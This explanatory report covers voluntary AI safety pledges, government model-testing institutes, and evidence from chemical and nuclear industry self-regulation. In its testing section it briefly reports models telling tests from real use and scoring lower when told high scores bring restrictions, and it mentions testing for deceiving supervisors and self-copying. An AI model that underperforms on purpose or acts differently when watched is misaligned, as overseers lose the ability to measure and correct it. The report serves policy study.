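# Voluntary commitments and government testing of frontier AI models

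## What pledges and government tests consist of

Since 2023, governments have managed the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) largely without compulsion. They collect voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company to a government or to other companies, with no legal penalty for breaking them. They also run evaluation institutes, government bodies whose technical staff test AI models, usually with the developer's agreement, and study their risks. Britain's institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the US center, was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

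### Frontier models and their dangers

An AI model is a program that learns from data. Developers don't write its abilities in by hand. Instead, training software adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of a vast number of internal connections, until the model produces useful text, code or images. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that models' inner workings remain poorly understood. A developer who wants to know whether a model can write a computer virus therefore has to have it try, which is why governments test models.

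A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, meaning models that can handle many kinds of task. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include models up to a year behind the state of the art, so a model can stop qualifying as newer ones surpass it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its protections fairly easily.

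Governments test mainly for harms that could be very large. Of these, cyberattacks are the best documented. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which one AI system, working alone, found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. They also cite a developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is harder to interpret. In one study a model beat 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures, but making a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and nobody knows how much these requirements still hold novices back. Testers cannot run the experiment directly, for legal and safety reasons.

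Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about whether this could happen. It would require a model that has the necessary skills, tends to use them against its overseers, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Testers therefore check whether models have these skills, such as deceiving a supervisor or copying themselves to another computer.

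### Five parts of a programme

A working programme needs a promise from the company, access to the model, a test, a report of the result, and a consequence if the result is bad. Each of these can go wrong. Suppose, for example, a company has built a frontier model called Heron and plans to release it in six weeks, and the worry is that it could enable cyberattacks.

The company made its promise a year ago in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which risks the company tests for, which results it would treat as dangerous and how it would respond. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. Each was to set thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the policy requires action, and to hold back a model altogether if its risks could not be kept below them.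 Thresholds vary a good deal in practice, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, says that the terms have no universally accepted definition. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would not release a model with a "high" risk, while Microsoft would review such a model further and mitigate the risk.

Heron's company promised not to release a model that could break into a well-defended network without expert help, unless safeguards made misuse unlikely. Nobody has settled what "well-defended" means. The company can also rewrite the policy before Heron is ready. The Seoul signatories kept the same freedom, provided they explain their changes publicly.

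The next step is an access agreement, a contract or memorandum under which the company lets an institute test the model. Pre-release testing is testing by outsiders before the public can use a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how deeply testers can reach into a model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Black-box access only lets testers send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access opens some of the internals and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access opens the whole system.

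Heron's testers get black-box access to the finished product for one week. Heron refuses many of their requests for attack code, and they cannot tell whether it is unable to write the code or has only been trained to refuse. To avoid this problem, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* called for a "helpful only" version of each model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Developers frequently give the American testing center, CAISI, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from its parent agency, NIST. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers also had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate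 for most evaluations.

Testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The AI Security Institute set out a plan that starts with automated question sets and puzzles in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a computer system. These take a few days to run. If a score is worrying, testers spend a week or two examining the model by hand. If there is a big jump in ability, specialists probe the model over several weeks, perhaps with an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as web search. Separate safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections against misuse hold up.

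Test results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do. If Heron can complete a break-in in only 2 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a tester who makes ten attempts has about an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no success. With 150 attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A criminal could make 150 attempts in a weekend, but a tester with one week and forty other tasks may not have time. Another difficulty is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues. They also report that in some experiments, models scored lower than usual when given information that a high score would bring restrictions.

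So Heron's testers miss the break-in. They write that they saw no complete attack in the time available, and the company shortens this in its launch document to a finding of no serious cyber risk. Outsiders cannot compare the two statements because the full report is confidential. The confidentiality is reasonable, since the report may contain trade secrets or hints for attackers. The AI Safety Institute (2024) planned early on to publish only some of its results, and warned that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". But a company that quotes from a confidential report can still choose what to emphasize. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

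Suppose instead that the testers find the break-in. The AI Safety Institute described its work as a secondary check, said it was not a regulator, and left release decisions to the companies. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the American agreements. So Heron's company adds a filter against suspicious requests, decides for itself that the remaining risk is below its threshold, and releases the model on the planned date. This may be a good outcome if the filter works, but nobody outside the company has the authority to overrule the decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires an outside body that can see the conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences. Heron's testers can see much of the conduct and ask awkward questions about it, but they cannot impose consequences.

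### From a pledge to a licence

The least binding arrangement is a pure pledge, such as those the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. A pledge needs no vote in a legislature and can cover risks that lawmakers do not yet know how to define, but the government has no legal hold on a company that breaks its pledge or never makes one. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, rated industry self-regulation the weakest of four approaches. An industry group can bind its members, but not a provider that stays out or a person who modifies an open-weight model. Three of the measures in that comparison were impossible under self-regulation because each required a trusted outside verifier.

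In a pledge with outside checking, the verifier may be an institute with an access agreement or an auditor. In an external audit, an outside body checks a company's safety claims and practices using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels. The lowest matches the best practice of early 2026 and relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, though they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Outside checking gives the government evidence beyond the company's public statements, but the government has to pay for scarce experts and protect confidential information, and it still depends on the company's willingness to grant access.

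The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A model is covered if its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes that a government commission license private standards bodies, and that developers choose whether to seek certification from them.

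A code of practice tied to a law goes further. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and companies may sign a voluntary code that helps them show they meet those duties. More than two dozen had signed by December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The law still applies to companies that don't sign. This approach lets the government fall back on the law and judge companies by a common standard, but it is somewhat slower and more complicated, since officials must pass the law, agree the code and then judge whether a signatory has done enough.

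A reporting duty makes disclosure mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers to share certain information about risks. Companies that would never have volunteered this information must now disclose it, and a false statement can have legal consequences as well as embarrass the company. A reporting duty does not give the state control over releases, so a developer can accurately report a danger and launch the model anyway. Officials also need enough expertise to understand the reports.

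Under a licence, a company needs permission before it may train or release a model. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices in roughly this way. Rost counts more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices that the agency has authorised, and rates its accountability "strong" because it can recall a product or withdraw authorisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar rule for AI, under which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. The power to stop a harmful model in advance is very useful if regulators can recognise one. If they cannot, licensing delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, and the government is blamed both for approving harmful models and for holding back harmless ones. The White House said in its 2026 order that nothing in the section on frontier models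 authorises a mandatory licence.

Governments can combine voluntary and binding measures. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) describes a proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues to encourage self-regulation, let regulators penalise violations and require licences for frontier systems.

### Paternalism, bureaucracy and ineffectiveness

Critics object to these programmes on three grounds that are easily confused. One is paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as a state or individual interfering with someone against that person's will, and justifying it by claiming that the person will be better off or protected from harm. Pomona College's *Paternalism* (2012), a course handout, sets this beside John Stuart Mill's principle that power over an unwilling person is rightful only "to prevent harm to others". Stopping Heron because criminals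 could use it against hospitals might be a bad decision, but it would not be paternalistic, because it would override the wishes of the company, and perhaps of its customers, to protect patients.

The charge of paternalism is stronger where the protected person is the user. The AI Security Institute studies psychological risks and the safety of AI advice, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at addiction to AI, but measuring such things does not interfere with anyone. A programme that led companies to withhold a model or feature from competent adults for their own protection would be evidence of paternalism. Evidence against it would include measures that target harm to third parties, and companies declining to take part without suffering for it. Whether companies can decline without consequences needs checking case by case. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework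 for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a legal commentary on Executive Order 14409, warns that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because refusal could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation.

Bureaucracy means expense and delay without matching benefit. Every test takes some time or money, so showing that a test has a burden is not enough to show that it is bureaucratic. The 2026 order opens with this complaint, rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" that would stifle innovation. To support it, a critic would need to show that releases slipped, that a company had to take staff off other work, or that several agencies repeated the same test, and then that the effort turned up little that anyone used. Evidence that a programme grew steadily more complicated would also count, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*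 raises concerns about this tendency in regulation. Strong evidence against the complaint would be flaws that outsiders found and the company fixed before launch, with only a short delay.

A programme is ineffective if it changes neither conduct nor risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published just before the Seoul summit of May 2024, made a version of this criticism of Britain's AI Safety Institute. It argued that the safety institute's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary arrangement. Remedies for ineffectiveness often conflict with remedies for bureaucracy. If Heron's testers get four weeks instead of one, they are more likely to find the break-in, but the company may miss its launch date.

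It is much easier to check whether companies changed their conduct than whether risk fell. Evidence about conduct includes whether companies published what they promised, gave testers access on time, and delayed or altered a model after a bad result. Some might have done these things anyway, so the best evidence compares the same company before and after it signed, or signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Risk may hardly fall even if a company keeps every promise, because a rival can release an equally dangerous open-weight model. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of lower risk, since catastrophes are rare. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world, which they attributed partly to the lack of incident reporting. More persuasive evidence would be that attacks that used to succeed fail after a safeguard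 is repaired, or that novices get measurably less help from the models actually available.

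## What voluntary programmes did in other industries, 1979 to 2022

American nuclear utilities set up their own safety inspectorate in 1979, and chemical manufacturers adopted a code of conduct ten years later. Researchers have since compared chemical companies that joined voluntary programmes with those that stayed out, using the toxic emissions reports that US factories have had to file since 1987.

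### Why a company would bind itself

A company that signs a voluntary code accepts costs that no law imposes, often in the hope of avoiding regulation. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied a US pollution programme and found that public recognition and the chance to avoid legal liability and the cost of mandatory rules gave companies strong incentives to join. Innes and Sam (2008) examined a related motive in the same programme, the hope that the government would police participants less strictly.

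A company may also share a reputation with its rivals. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls showed that Americans who lived more than a few miles from a chemical plant did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful manufacturer could lose public trust because of a careless one's accident. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that such codes arose only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

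Other benefits go to the individual company. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014), a paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), mentions lower costs and a better reputation among environmentally minded customers and investors. Insurers can charge members less, as they did in nuclear power. King and Lenox point out that membership is also informal insurance, because after an accident a member can argue that it followed accepted practice. That argument is most useful to the companies most likely to have an accident.

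### Free riding and the threat of regulation

If a pledge prevents regulation, every company in the industry benefits, including those that never signed. Free riding means taking such a shared benefit without helping to provide it.

In an invented example, ten identical firms face a 40 percent chance of regulation that would cost each of them $500 million. Joining a voluntary programme costs a firm $10 million and lowers the chance of regulation by one percentage point. If all ten join, the chance falls to 30 percent, which saves each firm an expected $50 million, for a net gain of $40 million. But a firm's own decision to join saves it only $5 million, so it does better by staying out while the other nine join.

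| Situation of one firm | Chance of regulation | Expected cost of regulation | Cost of joining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten firms join | 30% | $150 million | $10 million | $160 million |
| It stays out, nine join | 31% | $155 million | none | $155 million |
| Nobody joins | 40% | $200 million | none | $200 million |
| New government, all ten join | 4% | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
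| New government, nobody joins | 5% | $25 million | none | $25 million |

If every firm reasons this way, nobody joins and they all end up $40 million worse off than if they had signed together. A pledge can still attract members if a firm is large enough to affect the chance of regulation by itself, or if someone makes staying out expensive. A firm whose signature lowered the chance of regulation by three percentage points would save $15 million and should join whatever the others do. If an insurer charged non-members an extra $6 million, the free rider's total cost would rise to $161 million, and it would be slightly better off joining.

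The last two rows describe an incoming government with little interest in regulating. The chance of regulation is now 5 percent, and the pledge lowers it to 4 percent. Each firm would pay $10 million to save $5 million, so joining would lose money even for the group as a whole. This is mainly because the risk is lower to begin with. Even if the pledge still removed a quarter of it, as before, each firm would save only $6.25 million. Companies might stay in for the sake of customers or reputation, but the threat of regulation would no longer give them enough reason to.

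Companies can also free ride from inside a programme. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two ways this happens. In adverse selection, poor performers join to hide among better ones. In moral hazard, companies sign and then skimp on the work because nobody can see whether they do it.

The $500 million in the example is the firm's cost and excludes the harm that regulation would prevent. A pledge can therefore serve an industry without protecting the public. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill gave coal ash as an example in its 2011 report. American utilities opposed rules on this toxic waste from power stations and relied on a voluntary action plan, and the EPA stepped back from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

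### Responsible Care

The chemical industry launched Responsible Care in Canada in 1985, in response to the Bhopal disaster. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association ratified its own version in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but did not specify results. One code required ongoing reductions in waste without saying how large, and King and Lenox note that a company could have satisfied it by using less office paper. Each member's chief executive signed a self-assessment every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

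King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with an estimate of what a facility of its size and type would normally emit. Companies that joined the programme were larger and better known. They also polluted more for their size and line of business, as one would expect if poor performers were joining to deflect criticism.

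After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year on the study's measure. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only companies outside the programme improved faster than they had before it began.

There are some reasons for caution. When King and Lenox compared each company before and after it joined or left, the disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had changed status, so this test had little statistical power. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and so appeared to pollute more at the outset. And the programme may have helped by directing public pressure at the companies that stayed out, an effect the comparison cannot detect.

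The deeper difficulty is that companies choose whether to join, and whatever led them to join may also affect their emissions. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, an early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, explains that this could bias the result either way. A simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is if companies join because they find pollution hard to cut and want advice, and better than it is if they join because they were going to clean up anyway.

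Their remedy uses companies with several plants. Suppose local politics in New Jersey push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so Dow is more likely to join for reasons unrelated to its Louisiana plant. Pollution at plants like the Louisiana one should then show the effect of membership itself. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, equivalent to about four years of the industry's usual progress in cutting pollution. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana, which is debatable within one company. The early version, with fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution intensity, and increases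 of 7 to 9 percent in only some of its calculations. The evidence that membership didn't reduce emissions therefore looks stronger than the evidence for how much it raised them.

Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents than at reducing emissions. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method used to correct for selection. Companies may have taken more care over explosions, which everyone notices, than over emissions that few people would trace to them.

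The industry responded to its critics with outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and a security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005 every member had to have independent auditors certify its management system. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no discernible effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities.

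That result is disappointing for anyone who expects audits to make a weak pledge effective, but these audits certified only that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They did not require it to reach any particular level of emissions. In a 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues add that the law covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, so much of what the auditors were checking had become compulsory.

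### The 33/50 programme

The EPA began its first voluntary programme in 1991. It invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995, and offered recognition and awards in return. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) treat it as a test of whether a programme can work without a specific incentive to take part. Only some of the invited companies joined, but they accounted for a large share of toxic emissions, according to *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, an article in the magazine Resources.

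Releases fell, and economists have disagreed about why ever since. One problem is that cuts were counted from 1988. A plant whose releases were already falling by 10 percent a year would have cut them by 34 percent by 1992 and 52 percent by 1995, meeting both targets even if the programme had no effect on it.

Khanna and Damon corrected for selection and found that participating chemical firms reduced their releases more than others did. But Innes and Sam report that this effect disappeared in a later analysis that allowed for the general trend over time. Researchers also disagree about what to count as a participant. A parent company might sign while only some of its factories took part, so Vidovic and Khanna looked at individual facilities. They found that a company's dirtier facilities were more likely to participate, but that participation did not cause the decline in releases. Bi and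 Khanna (2012) also used facility-level data, for 1988 to 1995, but found that participants cut their releases significantly faster, although the effect was weaker in part of the analysis.

This evidence is consistent with a modest benefit. But much of the dispute is about what participants would have done anyway, and they met a target that counted three years of earlier reductions, so their success cannot settle it.

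### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission investigating the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by December the utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has no legal authority over the utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds that authority. It licenses reactors, fines their operators and can order a shutdown.

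According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, INPO sent a team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, to inspect each site every 24 months. The team analysed data from the plant for two weeks, spent two weeks there, and took another week or two over the report. They watched operators work through simulated emergencies. INPO paid its staff industry salaries, which government inspectorates usually can't do. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million.

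Each site received a grade from 1 to 5. At an annual meeting, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them everyone's grades. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, could inspect the grades and charged sites with good grades less for insurance. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

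INPO's reputation for toughness came largely from its handling of one plant. From 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company responded poorly, so INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters. These concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several executives lost their jobs.

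Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on well over 100 interviews and concluded that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety. Workers' radiation exposure and emergency reactor shutdowns both fell substantially over INPO's first 30 years. But it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the regulator was inspecting the same plants and practically every utility joined at once, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study the chemical industry partly because programmes that nearly everyone joins at the same time are so hard to evaluate. The case for INPO therefore relies on a plausible account of how it worked, without the kind of comparison group that supports the case against Responsible Care.

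INPO kept its reports confidential, arguing that utilities would become defensive if their failings were public. In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), Congress's auditors at the GAO found no evidence that the regulator was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. However, about a dozen times in two years, the regulator had dropped plans for a public notice about safety because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1982 the regulator had also cut one type of inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

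In 1993 the Los Angeles Times reported, in *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, that a watchdog group had compared secret INPO reports with the NRC's public ones. The group found operating problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed.

### What the stronger programme had

The most obvious difference between INPO and the early Responsible Care is that INPO had knowledgeable inspectors, while Responsible Care companies graded themselves. What inspectors examine seems to matter as much as their independence. In the summer of 1984 an NRC team reviewed management controls at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The plant later suffered a series of equipment failures that the team had not foreseen, and, according to GAO, the NRC switched to inspections that covered the hardware. Responsible Care's certifiers also concentrated on management systems, so they could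 miss equipment problems too.

The programmes also differed in what happened after a bad finding. A trade association has difficulty punishing its members because competition law limits the penalties that rivals may impose on one another. INPO could embarrass an executive, but it relied on others for harsher penalties. The insurer could raise premiums or withdraw cover, and the NRC could close the plant. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet". Andrew King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks on compliance and either pressure from campaigning organisations or a threat of regulation.

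A regulator adds little to a voluntary programme if it lets the companies check themselves. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary scheme under which large investment banks assessed their own risks. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the banks misjudged their exposure to falling house prices, and the SEC's chairman then shut the scheme down in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed".

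INPO had all of these features at once, so it would be rash to credit its record to any one of them. Nuclear power was also an unusually easy industry to organise, with a few dozen companies, a small number of reactor designs, and government regulation that limited competition among utilities.

### How far this applies to AI

The White House's 2023 pledges have much in common with the early Responsible Care. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored how well the signatories complied, describes wording that was often vague and a programme with no penalties or monitoring system. The pledges were to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect, so companies signed them knowing that regulation might follow. The worked example applies fairly directly to such a pledge, including the part about a change of government.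 AI companies probably share a reputation too, because a catastrophe involving one company's model would bring demands for rules on all of them.

In some ways the AI industry looks more like nuclear power. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each is large enough that signing a commitment can affect what governments do, which weakens the incentive to free ride. Expertise is scarce and expensive, so a public testing body has trouble paying enough to hire experts, a problem INPO solved with the industry's money. But INPO inspected on the industry's behalf while the state held the power to punish. In the voluntary AI programmes, government institutes do the testing and the companies decide how to respond to the results. Insurers could put some of the missing pressure on developers, but only if developers could not easily operate without insurance.

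Competition is a bigger obstacle. Utilities could share their lessons freely because they barely competed, whereas an AI company that delays a model for a month may lose customers to a company that doesn't. The BP commission saw the same problem when it considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, where companies worried about exposing proprietary technology to competitors. Drilling equipment also kept changing, and an AI model may be obsolete within two years, whereas inspectors can return to the same reactor every two years for decades.

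No one could yet repeat King and Lenox's study for AI. The study depended on a law that made every large factory report the same chemicals in the same units, whether or not it had joined a voluntary programme. King and Lenox warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI has no comparable register of harm, and most of the leading American developers signed the 2023 pledges, so there are few similar non-signatories to compare them with. The remaining option is to compare a company's conduct before and after it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report whether signing changed what they did.

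## The first AI pledges and institutes, 2023 to 2024

On 21 July 2023 President Biden met seven AI companies at the White House and announced that they had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text and calls the pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Within four months Biden had added a compulsory reporting rule, and Britain and the United States had each founded an institute to test AI models.

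### The eight commitments

The first commitment covers red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws. The fifth covers watermarks, which are signals hidden in an image or recording, and provenance data, which records where a file came from. The table lists the most concrete action in each commitment and what the wording does not specify.

| Commitment | Action that someone could check | What the wording leaves open |
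|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Staff and outside experts red-team every major new model | How much testing is enough, and which results should stop a release |
| 2. Sharing information | The company sets up or joins a forum on safety standards | What members must tell one another |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Only staff who need the weights can reach them, and the company looks for insider threats | How secure is "appropriately secure" |
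| 4. Outside reports of flaws | The company offers bounties or prizes for finding flaws in its AI systems | Which flaws qualify, and how much a report earns |
| 5. Marking AI-made content | The company marks audio and images and builds a tool to recognise them | The deadline, and how easily someone could remove the mark |
| 6. Public reporting | The company publishes a report on each significant new model, including safety tests | Which models are significant, and which results are too dangerous to publish |
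| 7. Research on societal risks | None | How much research, and on what |
| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | None | How much support, and for which projects |

The sixth commitment is the easiest to check, because the company promises a public report and anyone can see whether it exists and covers the promised subjects. The third names equally concrete actions, but describing a company's defences in detail would help thieves, so a proper check needs an inspector with inside access. Almost anything could satisfy the last two, in which companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and to protecting children. These commitments are about as demanding as the chemical industry's promise to reduce waste by an unspecified amount.

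Even the better commitments don't specify how much a company must do to fulfill them. Wang and colleagues found no such criteria in the text, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score companies.

The testing pledge includes a useful list of dangers. Companies agreed to pay significant attention to bias and discrimination, to whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons or find and exploit software flaws, and to whether it could control physical equipment or copy itself. But they did not say what they would do if a test went badly. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that nothing required senior managers to see the results before approving a release. Nor did anything require outside experts to test the final version of a model rather than an earlier one that might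 still change.

Ee and O'Brien also noticed that the companies had avoided the question of open weights. Meta had already let the public download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were reluctant to do so. The seven companies promised to release weights only when they intended to, which covered theft and accidental release but let each company keep its existing approach to open weights.

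The administration's announcement was broader than the text of the commitments. According to the July fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would test their AI systems before release and make sure users know "when content is AI generated". In the full text, the testing pledge applies only to major releases of certain models, and the pledge to mark AI-generated content does not cover writing.

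### Which companies and which models

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence.

Officials changed the scope of the pledges between the first two rounds. In July, pledges about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The pledges therefore didn't cover models already on sale or a company's next model if it only matched GPT-4. The second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied them to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one.

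Suppose a company's best model scores 50 on some measure of overall ability, the industry leader's scores 80, and the company releases a new model that scores 70. The September wording requires tests and a report for the new model, but the July wording does not. If the company then releases a cheaper model that scores 65, neither version applies, even though many more people may use it.

The September text was looser in other respects. Companies now had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for a company like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to help anyone build a radiological weapon. Companies would also test models and share information consistent with their "contractual obligations". A company could use that phrase to avoid sharing awkward information, since it writes many of its own contracts.

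Wang and colleagues criticised giving the same list of commitments to companies in very different businesses. Some signatories largely didn't develop models, so a promise to guard their unreleased weights meant little.

### Whether the companies promised anything new

Many people in 2023 saw the pledges as a modest success. Tim Fist, a fellow at a Washington think tank, argued in a commentary from CNAS (2023) that the agreement was meaningful because the first seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier model. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection, called the announcement a "small but positive first step", according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*.

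Critics often said that the companies had promised what they already did. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, made this point in *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* (2023) and also complained that nobody could enforce the pledges. At least for OpenAI, the first and sixth commitments, on testing and reporting, did largely describe existing practice. Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour, and it published an account of what they found.

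The criticism fits the second commitment less well. Five days after the White House meeting, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The four founders may have been planning it anyway. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might ease worries that competition law would prevent companies from cooperating on safety, which would be a benefit even if the pledge added nothing.

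A promise to continue an existing practice can still be useful, because it makes stopping more embarrassing for the company. But it is poor evidence that the government changed anyone's behaviour. Ee and O'Brien also left open whether the pledges would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

### The compulsory part: Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made some reporting by AI companies mandatory. He based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023).

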